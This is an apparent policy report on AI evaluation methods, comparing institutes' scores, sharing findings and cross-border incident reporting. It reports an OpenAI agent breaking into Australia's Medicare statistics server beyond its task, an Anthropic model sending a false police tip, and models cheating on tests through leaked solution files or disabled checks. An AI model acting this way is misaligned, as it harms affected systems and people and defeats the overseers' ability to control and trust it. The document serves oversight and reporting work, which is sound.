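The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that came out of the Network's December 2025 meeting. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it, and state this in the report
- explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test
- decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and choose prompts and settings to match
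- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited
- report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation behind it
- make the main findings easy for non-specialists to understand
- estimate the uncertainty in their results and test under realistic conditions
- consider how performance and reliability vary across languages and cultures

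Reporting scores separately for each domain is important because two institutes could both give a model 60 per cent overall when one found 80 per cent in biology and 40 per cent in hacking, and the other found the reverse.

These principles are general enough that an institute could claim to follow them whether it used five tasks or five thousand. Members thought report templates would help others repeat a test, but they couldn't agree how flexible the templates should be. This disagreement is the one most likely to affect comparisons, because a loose template lets an institute omit a setting its partner needs, while a rigid one may not fit a new kind of test.

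### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

The Network's first best practice document turns many of these principles into a procedure. The document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, agents and behaviour, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't.

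Those exclusions cover much of what allied governments most want to compare. An institute that wants to know whether an agent can break into a network, or whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a pathogen, will find only part of the answer here, though NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also suit agents.

#### Objectives and benchmarks

An evaluator should first write down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. "Mathematical ability" is too vague, because a test could measure calculation, proof or the ability to understand a word problem. If the quantity has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. It then has to justify the claim that its chosen tasks measure that quantity.

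The next step is to survey existing benchmarks. NAAIMES recommends reading some of the questions by hand, checking how the benchmark scores answers, and finding out whether it measures the ability directly or only something related to it. A human score is a useful reference, since 10 per cent may be poor on one test and impressive on another.

A benchmark can be so easy that it doesn't separate strong models, which evaluators call saturation. It can also be contaminated, meaning its questions were in the model's training data. Keeping questions private reduces this risk but makes it harder for another institute to repeat the test. Some test writers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the questions, though the data may have included them even if the model can't.

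NAAIMES also warns that automation can distort the choice of test. Evaluators may come to favour questions that a machine can score, such as multiple choice, even when they want to know whether a model can plan an experiment.

#### Comparability

The document's most useful advice is to treat how a model produces answers separately from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for all the models or versions they compare. The prompts and settings need to be the same only if the purpose of the test requires it. Evaluators should hold everything else constant when testing whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another, but adapt the prompts to each model when testing the most it can do.

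Two institutes can follow the guidance faithfully and still get different scores. If both want a model's best performance, one may search harder for the best prompt. Each could report two scores, one from a small common set-up and one from its own best effort. Comparing the scores from the common set-up would show whether the institutes' basic equipment gives the same results, and the second score would show how much the extra effort gained.

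Test conditions should also resemble real use as closely as is practical and affordable for the evaluator. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice. Full tests can be expensive. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars per agent.

#### Elicitation

When evaluators try out prompts, they can end up fitting them to the quirks of particular questions. The score then exaggerates what the model would do on new ones. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

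1. Two to five questions for exploring by hand how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, for improving prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

The percentages are only a starting point, and a large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning set. On a small benchmark, the split leaves few questions for the final score. If institutes working separately each make their own random split, their final scores will come from different questions. They should agree on one evaluation set before any of them starts tuning.

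Evaluators should record every setting they tried, including those they abandoned, and how each change affected the results. They should also document whether the model's safeguards were on and any attempts to get round them. NAAIMES regards preregistration as best practice, which means agreeing on the plan, and even drafting the report, before connecting to the model.

#### Running and logging

Evaluators should number each version of the test so that readers can tell a fix from a change in design. They should also label their logs to separate trial runs from the final run. The logs should include everything the model received and wrote, everything its tools returned, and the full record of any model judge that scored the answers.

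Reading the logs can expose cheating, such as a model searching the internet for the answers, finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or disabling a check that its program fails. A model may also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any transcript in which a model mentions being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often this happens.

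To detect a badly hosted model, NAAIMES suggests running the small exploratory set and comparing the result with published scores. The set's five questions will reveal a model that produces nonsense, but they are too few to detect a ten-point drop in its score. An institute also risks bias if it looks for errors only when its score is lower than the developer's, because its results will drift towards the developer's over time. It should investigate surprisingly high scores just as carefully.

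### How the guidance relates to NIST AI 800-2

Much of the detail is in NIST AI 800-2, which the American centre released in draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It is mainly for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside evaluators, but NIST also invited comments from people who buy AI systems and read evaluation reports.

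The Network's guidance shares the basic structure of the first two parts but has no equivalent of the third. It takes its three design principles (comparability, realistic conditions and cost control) from the American draft and repeatedly refers readers there for more. It adds mainly advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation.

The Network's guidance draws on an American text, so an allied institute that follows the guidance also relies on that text. The Network's July document still cites the text's initial draft. Institutes that share methods have fewer differences to reconcile, but the Network can't fully control advice that one member may revise by itself. Institutes should state which edition of each document they followed.

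### Answers to the open questions

The San Diego meeting left five questions open. Members asked how flexible templates should be, how much evaluators should disclose, how to test whole systems, and what to do first when resources are short. Canada's institute has since addressed the disclosure question. Members also asked whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the thing being measured could lead to harm. A risk model clearly helps when testing whether an agent can steal passwords, but it may not help with a general mathematics benchmark.

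#### Singapore on whole systems

Most people use a model as part of a larger product that adds company documents, filters and tools. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that invents a refund policy. A more autonomous system might pay the wrong refund, or claim to have paid one when it hadn't.

The institute recommends testing such a system as its users access it, with the same filters, memory and tools, but isolated so that the tests don't affect live services. The test tasks should match the system's purpose. A system that writes medical notes, for instance, should work from summaries of consultations instead of answering multiple-choice questions.

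Scoring depends on how much freedom the agent has. If a bank requires an agent to check a customer's identity before opening an account, the tester should check the order of the steps. If the agent can choose its own route, penalising an unusual order would be unfair, and the tester should check whether the right file or account changed. Singapore's institute also wants testers to compare what an agent did with what it says it did.

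The institute suggests listing failures that nobody will tolerate, rather than setting a universal pass mark, and comparing everything else with an earlier version, a similar system or a person doing the same work. This is sensible advice for a company choosing a product, but less helpful to two governments that want to compare results, because a hospital and a bank will use different tasks and tolerate different failures.

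AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the pilot's main report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks and most often relied on test data made for the particular use. Singapore's institute accepts that results are hard to compare across deployments and calls for shared reporting standards. NIST (2026) proposed a draft framework for evaluating whole systems, TEVV-Athlon, in August and took comments until October. Until there is a common method, institutes could add about twenty shared tasks to each local test and compare results on those, without making the rest of the test less realistic.

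#### France on limited resources

According to the AI Security Institute's summary, France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to first ask who will use the test to make a decision and which results would change what they do next. Evaluators should then start with a light test, test in more depth if they find a signal, and state the limits of their work.

Knowing the limit a ministry plans to set can save institutes from investigating gaps that don't matter. If two institutes score the same model at 54 and 62 per cent, and the ministry plans to restrict any model that scores above 40 per cent, both scores lead to the same action. If the limit is 58 per cent, only the higher score would lead to a restriction, so the gap is worth several weeks of work.

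Light tests can miss rare failures. If a model gives harmful help in 5 per cent of attempts, a test with 20 attempts has a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing. A light test that finds nothing is therefore a good reason to stop testing only if rare failures would not matter.

### Is an eight-point gap real?

Suppose institutes A and B give the same model the same 100 tasks, each of which requires it to find and explain a flaw in a program. Each institute runs each task once. A records 62 successes and B records 54. Their results task by task are as follows:

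| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| A fails | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The institutes agree on 80 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 20. Call the number that succeed only for A *b* (14), the number that succeed only for B *c* (6), and the total number of tasks *n* (100). The gap is (b − c)/n, or 8 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary with a different sample of similar tasks, is:

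SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With these numbers, the standard error of the gap is √(20 − 0.64)/100, or 4.4 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gap, from about −0.6 to 16.6 points. If the institutes repeated the comparison many times with new tasks, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true gap.

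The interval includes zero, so the institutes can't rule out that their methods are equally good at getting the model to succeed. But they can't conclude that their results agree either, since a gap of 16 points is also compatible with the data. With 400 tasks in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points and the interval would run from about 3.7 to 12.3, so chance in the choice of tasks would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

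The formula works because both institutes used the same tasks, so a hard task lowers both scores. If they had published only their totals, an analyst would have to treat the two sets of results as independent, which would give a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from about −5.6 to 21.6. Publishing the result for each task takes almost no extra work and makes the comparison much more precise.

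Officials often check instead whether the intervals around the two scores overlap, which can mislead them. In the 400-task version, the intervals are about 57 to 67 for A and about 49 to 59 for B. These overlap, even though the interval for the gap between the scores excludes zero.

Institutes can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. They would need about 240 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points, if their results disagreed as often as A's and B's. The split that NAAIMES recommends makes a gap harder to detect because it leaves fewer tasks to report. If A and B tuned their prompts on 75 of their 100 tasks and reported only the other 25, and the proportions stayed the same, the interval for the gap would run from about −9 to 25 points.

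The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks were ten programs with ten small variations each, the true uncertainty would probably be much larger. With only one attempt per task, neither institute can tell how many of the 20 disagreements were due to chance. Each institute should repeat the test and calculate its success rate on every task. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the per-task differences between the two institutes' rates, divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

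Generalised linear mixed models, a more elaborate statistical method, can estimate the difficulty of the questions and the performance of the AI models together. NIST's AI 800-3 demonstrates them on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The 8-point difference between A and B is their actual difference on the 100 tasks, while the interval applies to the wider range. ExecutiveGov notes that mixed models give more precise estimates when evaluators specify them correctly, so an institute with one statistician may be safer with the simple formula.

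### Finding out which institute is right

Even when the gap between two scores clearly isn't due to chance, an official can't tell from the gap alone which score to believe. A may have written better prompts, in which case its score is the better guide to what the model can do. A's agent may instead have cheated, or B's tools may have broken. Both scores may also be correct if the two tests measured different things.

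The quickest check is for the institutes to exchange scorers. If institute A's scorer gives institute B's transcripts 62 per cent, the difference in scoring explains the gap. If the gap remains, it comes from how the model produced its answers, and the institutes should read the logs for the 20 tasks on which they disagree.

In the invented case, suppose the institutes read the logs for the 14 tasks that succeeded only for A and find that, on seven, B's agent reached its token limit while still making progress. On three, A's agent found a file containing the solution. On two, the agents gave equally good answers but the scorers treated them differently. The other two differences have no obvious cause and may be luck. A should withdraw the three false successes, which lowers its score to 59, and B should acknowledge that its score understates what the model can do with a higher token limit.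 An official could not have learned any of this from the original totals.

The institutes also need to review a sample of the 80 tasks on which they agreed. If A's agent found solution files on three tasks, it may also have used solution files on some of the 48 tasks that both institutes counted as successes, and B's agent may have done the same.

An agent can write thousands of pages, more than people can read, so institutes increasingly use other models to search the logs. Chen and colleagues report that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did this and acknowledged that the method had limits and biases. As with model judges, people should label a random sample of the logs to measure how much the search misses.

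### A minimum record

Each institute should attach a short record to every score it sends to a partner. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains draft templates, written for NIST, for documentation meant for the public. A partner needs more detail, including the result for every task. The table shows records that A and B might have exchanged in the invented case.

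| Entry | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Best performance, to advise banks | Best performance, to advise a cyber agency |
| Model | Developer's version of 3 September, on its own servers | Same |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
| Test | Version 1.2.0, 100 tasks | Version 1.2.1, same 100 tasks |
| Tools | Command line and debugger, no internet | Same |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort | Same |
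| Budget per attempt | 5 million tokens read and written, no time limit | 1 million tokens read and written, no time limit |
| Elicitation | Three people for two weeks, on 40 other tasks | One person for three days, on 10 other tasks |
| Attempts and counting | One per task; refusals count as failures | Same |
| Scoring | Model judge, rubric version 3; people agreed on 29 of 30 sampled answers | Model judge, rubric version 2; people agreed on 27 of 30 |
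| Score and 95% interval | 62%, from 52 to 72 | 54%, from 44 to 64 |
| Result for each task | Attached | Attached |
| Known faults | None found so far | Some attempts reached the token limit |
| Code and logs | Exact code version recorded; B may read all logs | Exact code version recorded; A may request extracts |

An analyst can identify the likely causes of the gap before opening a log. B had a fifth of A's budget, spent less time on elicitation and used an older scoring rubric. The version numbers also suggest that B's copy of the test had been repaired, and the repair may have removed the solution files.

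B should next rerun all 100 tasks with A's budget. Rerunning only the 14 that B failed and A solved would take less work but would be misleading, because some of those failures were probably bad luck, and B would solve those tasks on a second attempt even with its old budget.

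## Sharing findings and warnings across borders

Once two institutes understand why their scores differ, they have to decide who else should see the scores. Anyone may read published results, while governments share confidential findings with a few named partners. An urgent warning should go to whoever can stop the harm, even if the sender doesn't yet understand what happened.

| | Published results | Confidential findings | Urgent warnings |
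|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends | Usually an institute, sometimes a developer | An institute or security agency | Usually the developer, which holds the logs |
| Who receives | Everyone | Named partner governments and the developer | The owner of the affected system, its government, then others at risk |
| How fast | Weeks, so the developer can fix flaws first | Days | Hours |
| What to withhold | Dangerous content, working attacks, many test questions | Whatever the recipient isn't cleared to see or a contract forbids | Anything not needed to stop the harm |

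Senders make mistakes when they apply the rules for one kind of message to another. For example, a developer that checks a warning as thoroughly as a publication will send it too late, as OpenAI did with Australia in 2026.

### Canada's case for publishing by default

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that evaluators should be as open as they safely can, an approach the institute calls selective disclosure. At a minimum, they should publish a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous test content, attack techniques that would help criminals, and questions that could end up in a model's training data.

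The Canadian institute uses an example from multilingual safety testing to show why evaluators should publish confidence intervals. In the example, a model gives acceptable answers to 83 of 100 risky requests in Swahili and 87 in English. The interval for 83 runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so the four-point gap may be chance, and reporting that the model is less safe in Swahili would go beyond the evidence.

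The testing institute can publish both scores, along with the model's name, how native speakers checked the translations and how often people disagreed with the model judge. It should privately send the developer any trick that defeated the safeguards. It should also withhold many of the questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training. For this reason, the Canadian institute thinks withholding only a few wouldn't help much, but evaluators still disagree about how many to withhold.

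Publishing a gap shows attackers which language to try, but they can find that out themselves in an afternoon, while a ministry without testers can't. The Network's 2025 language exercise fell short of the Canadian standard because it didn't disclose which model got which score. That was defensible in an exercise about methods, but it gave a Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot very little help.

A dangerous biological capability is much harder. Suppose an institute finds that a model without safeguards can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences, which could receive the following:

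- The public learns which version the institute tested, that the safeguards were off, how experts wrote and validated the questions, and the broad finding with its uncertainty.
- Trusted governments also learn which step the model helped with, how much it helped and whether the safeguards would have blocked it. They see the questions only after vetting and if they need them.
- The developer gets the transcripts and any method of getting round the safeguards, so that it can fix them.

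The two halves of the Canadian position conflict here. Readers can't judge whether a test measures what the institute claims without seeing the questions. The best substitute is to have a second institute with cleared staff repeat the test, and to note in the public statement whether that institute agreed.

The decision is harder still if the model is open-weight, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Naming the model would then point criminals towards it. The institute should probably warn governments and suppliers of dangerous biological materials first, and publish the name once they have had time to prepare.

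The Canadian post doesn't set a deadline for publication or specify who decides when two institutes disagree about publishing. But its list of what to withhold could supply the missing definition of "non-sensitive" for the repository promised in the Paris Declaration.

### Passing findings to a partner in confidence

In confidential exchanges, the sender has to decide what the partner needs in order to act. If AISI finds that a model can take over a common type of office network, a partner's cyber agency needs to know which settings made the attack possible and how to change them. It doesn't need a transcript of the attack, which would do more damage if it leaked.

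*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information into what the two institutes should share, what they should withhold and what they should decide case by case. Thurnherr also recommends that they keep monitoring the factors behind these decisions, because the factors change. For example, a sharing list that AISI wrote in spring 2026 would have needed revision by September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

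It is sensible to attach to each finding a short instruction on who may see it, whether the recipient may warn companies, and when the restriction ends. A government that lacks permission to warn anyone may learn that its hospitals are exposed but be unable to tell them.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

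OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare site, run by Services Australia. According to OpenAI's later email, it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

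| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and takes the site offline | 88 |
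| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month. It is unconfirmed whether any American agency or allied institute knew before Australia did. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman of OpenAI about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. By then OpenAI's security team had known for weeks, but Altman may not have.

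#### No duty to tell Australia

CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Data breach laws may apply when a company exposes personal information, but the agent apparently saw only statistics and internal files.

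Breach laws usually assume that the organisation holding the data will be the first to know about a breach. In this case, the company whose agent had broken in held the evidence, and the victim was unaware of the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email.

#### The October hearing

Kwon apologised to the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes the lesson he drew, that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

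An MP or senator also asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about a more recent hack within 48 hours. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

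Both companies supported mandatory reporting. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

#### Three delays with three remedies

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Australia then took nine days to inform its own AI institute. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the company's delay in reporting. A developer has to monitor its agents while they work, or review their logs much sooner, to shorten the delay in detection.

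*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a later American case of the same problem, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

The delay inside the Australian government is easier to fix. Services Australia told the national cyber agency on the day it confirmed the flaw, but four days later it still hadn't contacted the AI institute. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity said the initial effort had gone into verifying and limiting the problem and searching for anything else the agent had done. On 19 September a ministerial adviser suggested informing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A standing list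 of whom to notify would probably have brought the institute in sooner.

Government agencies can also be slow to report their own incidents. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, Services Australia reported 71 per cent of its notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those breaches involved personal data and different rules, but a law that sets reporting deadlines only for companies would not address delays by agencies.

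In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese said a bill due in 2027 would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government hasn't published the review's findings, so other countries can copy the recommendations but can't check the reasoning behind them.

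### The channels that exist

#### The European duty

The EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

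The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified even if it had happened in Europe.

The EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it, but it doesn't require the Commission to warn them when the AI Office receives a report.

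#### The American announcement

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, on 4 October 2026. A few days later it said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

However, the task force announced the reporting requirement before it had a procedure, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing one. On 17 October the task force's head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. Reports are to go to federal officials, but the announcements don't commit those officials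 to telling an affected ally.

Separate voluntary guidance from NIST and two American security agencies defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's instructions to the agent. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and it offers developers a way to report both.

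Congress could make reporting a legal duty. Under a bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce, which would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the worst cases. The bill provides for sharing information with American intelligence and law enforcement, but the published summary includes no similar provision for allies.

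#### The OECD's definitions

The OECD gives countries common definitions and a common format for reporting AI incidents. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In 2025 it published the reporting format, which has 29 criteria. It also runs a public incident monitor based on news reports, which is useful for spotting trends but can't alert governments to incidents the press hasn't yet reported.

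Governments still need these definitions to be compatible. The Medicare breach was probably a control incident under the American guidance, might have been only a hazard under the OECD's definition, and would probably not have counted as a serious incident in the EU. Three governments given the same facts could therefore file reports that seem to describe three different events. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also asked for consistent terms and common report formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

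#### Who hears about an incident abroad

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives it | Does it reach another government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office and national authorities | Within the EU; outside it, only if the Commission chooses |
| US task force | Developers | Federal officials | No announced duty to pass it on |
| US voluntary guidance | Developers | NIST and two security agencies | No duty to pass it on |
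| OECD format and monitor | Anyone using the format; journalists | The public or whoever adopts the format | Yes, but not as an alert |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other member companies | No |
| Australia's planned law | AI companies | Details not settled | Not settled |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details of how they use the agreement.

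None of these channels would have ensured that Australia heard about the breach in August. The cyber agencies could have passed on the warning quickly through their existing exchanges, but only after one of them learned of the breach.

Some proposed laws would also not have covered the OpenAI case. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear power and aviation, and would make reporting compulsory. But its regime applies only after a model is deployed, and the OpenAI model was unreleased. Any new reporting duty has to cover training and internal use.

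### Building the alert system promised in Paris

The Paris Declaration leaves the design of its alert system open. OpenAI signed it, but Australia and the United States did not, so the two governments involved in the Medicare case would have to join separately.

#### Severity levels

Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low, which was reasonable for a site holding only statistics. But an incident that does little harm can still involve a serious loss of control over a model, so partners should rate harm and loss of control separately. The higher rating should determine who is told about the incident and when. The levels and deadlines below are one possible scheme.

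| Level | Example | Tell the affected country | Tell other partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries to leave its test environment and a filter stops it | No individual notice | In a quarterly summary |
| 2 | An agent submits a false form to a public website | Within 72 hours | In a monthly summary |
| 3 | An agent gets past the security of a government system | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours |
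| 4 | An agent is still inside a system, or lives are at risk | Immediately, by telephone | The same day |

The Medicare breach would rate level 1 or 2 for harm but level 3 for loss of control. If OpenAI first understood the incident on 12 August, it would have had to tell Australia by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Partners with similar websites would have heard by 15 August.

#### Contact points and deadlines

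Each country needs one contact point staffed at all hours, probably at its national cyber agency. The developer should notify both that contact point and the owner of the affected system. Staff at the contact point would acknowledge the alert and inform the country's AI institute the same day. Partners should test the arrangement with an unannounced message every few months, since a written plan doesn't show whether anyone checks messages at weekends.

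If a developer reports only to its home government, that government should have to pass the alert to the affected country within the same deadline. This duty matters more than any other for countries that import their models, and the American announcements do not include it.

The reporting period should start when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident happened, not when it finishes investigating. A pending American rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure uses this approach. Companies will have 72 hours to report and can add information later, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A first alert about an AI agent needs to include only the affected system, the time, what the agent did, whether it still has access and whom to call.

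#### Confidentiality

Cyber agencies already mark alerts with a colour code that shows how widely recipients may share them, from named people to the general public. AI alerts could use the same code. They should also separate details about the model from what a defender needs, such as the flaw and the traces of an intrusion.

Secrecy should have an end date. In September a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A short delay gives the victim time to fix the flaw, but an open-ended veto would let either side hide an embarrassing incident. Partners could allow publication after, say, 30 days unless the flaw is still not fixed.

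### Objections from companies and governments

Developers fear that reports will expose trade secrets, such as how they train a model or what they plan to release. This is a fair objection to handing over complete logs, but a weaker one to sending a first alert. In its September email, OpenAI explained in a few sentences what its agent had done to the server, without revealing how it had built the agent.

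Liability is a more serious worry. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to investigate for longer and write less. Australia is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time. Such protection should cover reporting but not the conduct reported, or a company could escape penalties for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. It also needs to work across borders, because protection in Australia won't reassure a company that expects to be sued in California.

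Governments worry more about leaks. An alert sent to ten countries can leak from any of them, and a description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Sending the technical details only to the affected country reduces that risk, and other partners can manage at first with a description of the type of system and the defensive steps to take. But not sending a warning is also risky. The flaw in the Medicare site stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it, and a hostile agent could have found it too.

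Finally, too many alerts could bury the important ones. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data, and officials who received a report of every oddity in it would soon stop reading them. Summaries of near misses would help, as would a rule that lets the contact point change the developer's severity rating. Those changes would then provide a record of any developer that repeatedly rates serious incidents too low.

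## Turning shared methods into standards and recognising each other's results

Institutes that regularly exchange findings have to explain their methods each time unless they agree on a common one. If that method becomes a standard, developers know in advance what testers will ask of them. A government may also be able to accept a test done elsewhere instead of repeating it.

### From an institute's method to a legal requirement

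An institute can publish a method as guidance at any time. NIST released its draft AI 800-2 in January 2026, and the Network had built on it by July. Guidance is not binding, but legislators can give it legal weight without waiting for a standard. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers some protection to companies that follow NIST guidance on managing AI risks.

An international standard needs votes from national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42. AI institutes have no vote there, so they have to work through their national body. Each country has one vote, and China and India take part although neither belongs to the Network.

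| Stage at ISO/IEC | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve, and at least five must offer experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group, without a formal vote | Several months |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment until the committee reaches consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
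| Final draft | Same thresholds as the enquiry draft | 8 weeks, or skipped if the enquiry went smoothly |

A draft that goes through every stage spends at least 40 weeks in ballots and comment rounds. Committees usually plan for 18 to 36 months in total.

In Europe, shared methods become standards through CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. BSI is still a member, so British experts can help draft the standards. National bodies get 12 weeks for the enquiry and normally another eight for a formal vote. To pass, a standard needs 55 per cent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 per cent of the combined population of all the countries voting.

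The European Commission can start the process by requesting a standard to support a law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its officials attend the drafting meetings as counsellors but don't write the text. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission also decided to check the drafts it had requested before they went out for enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

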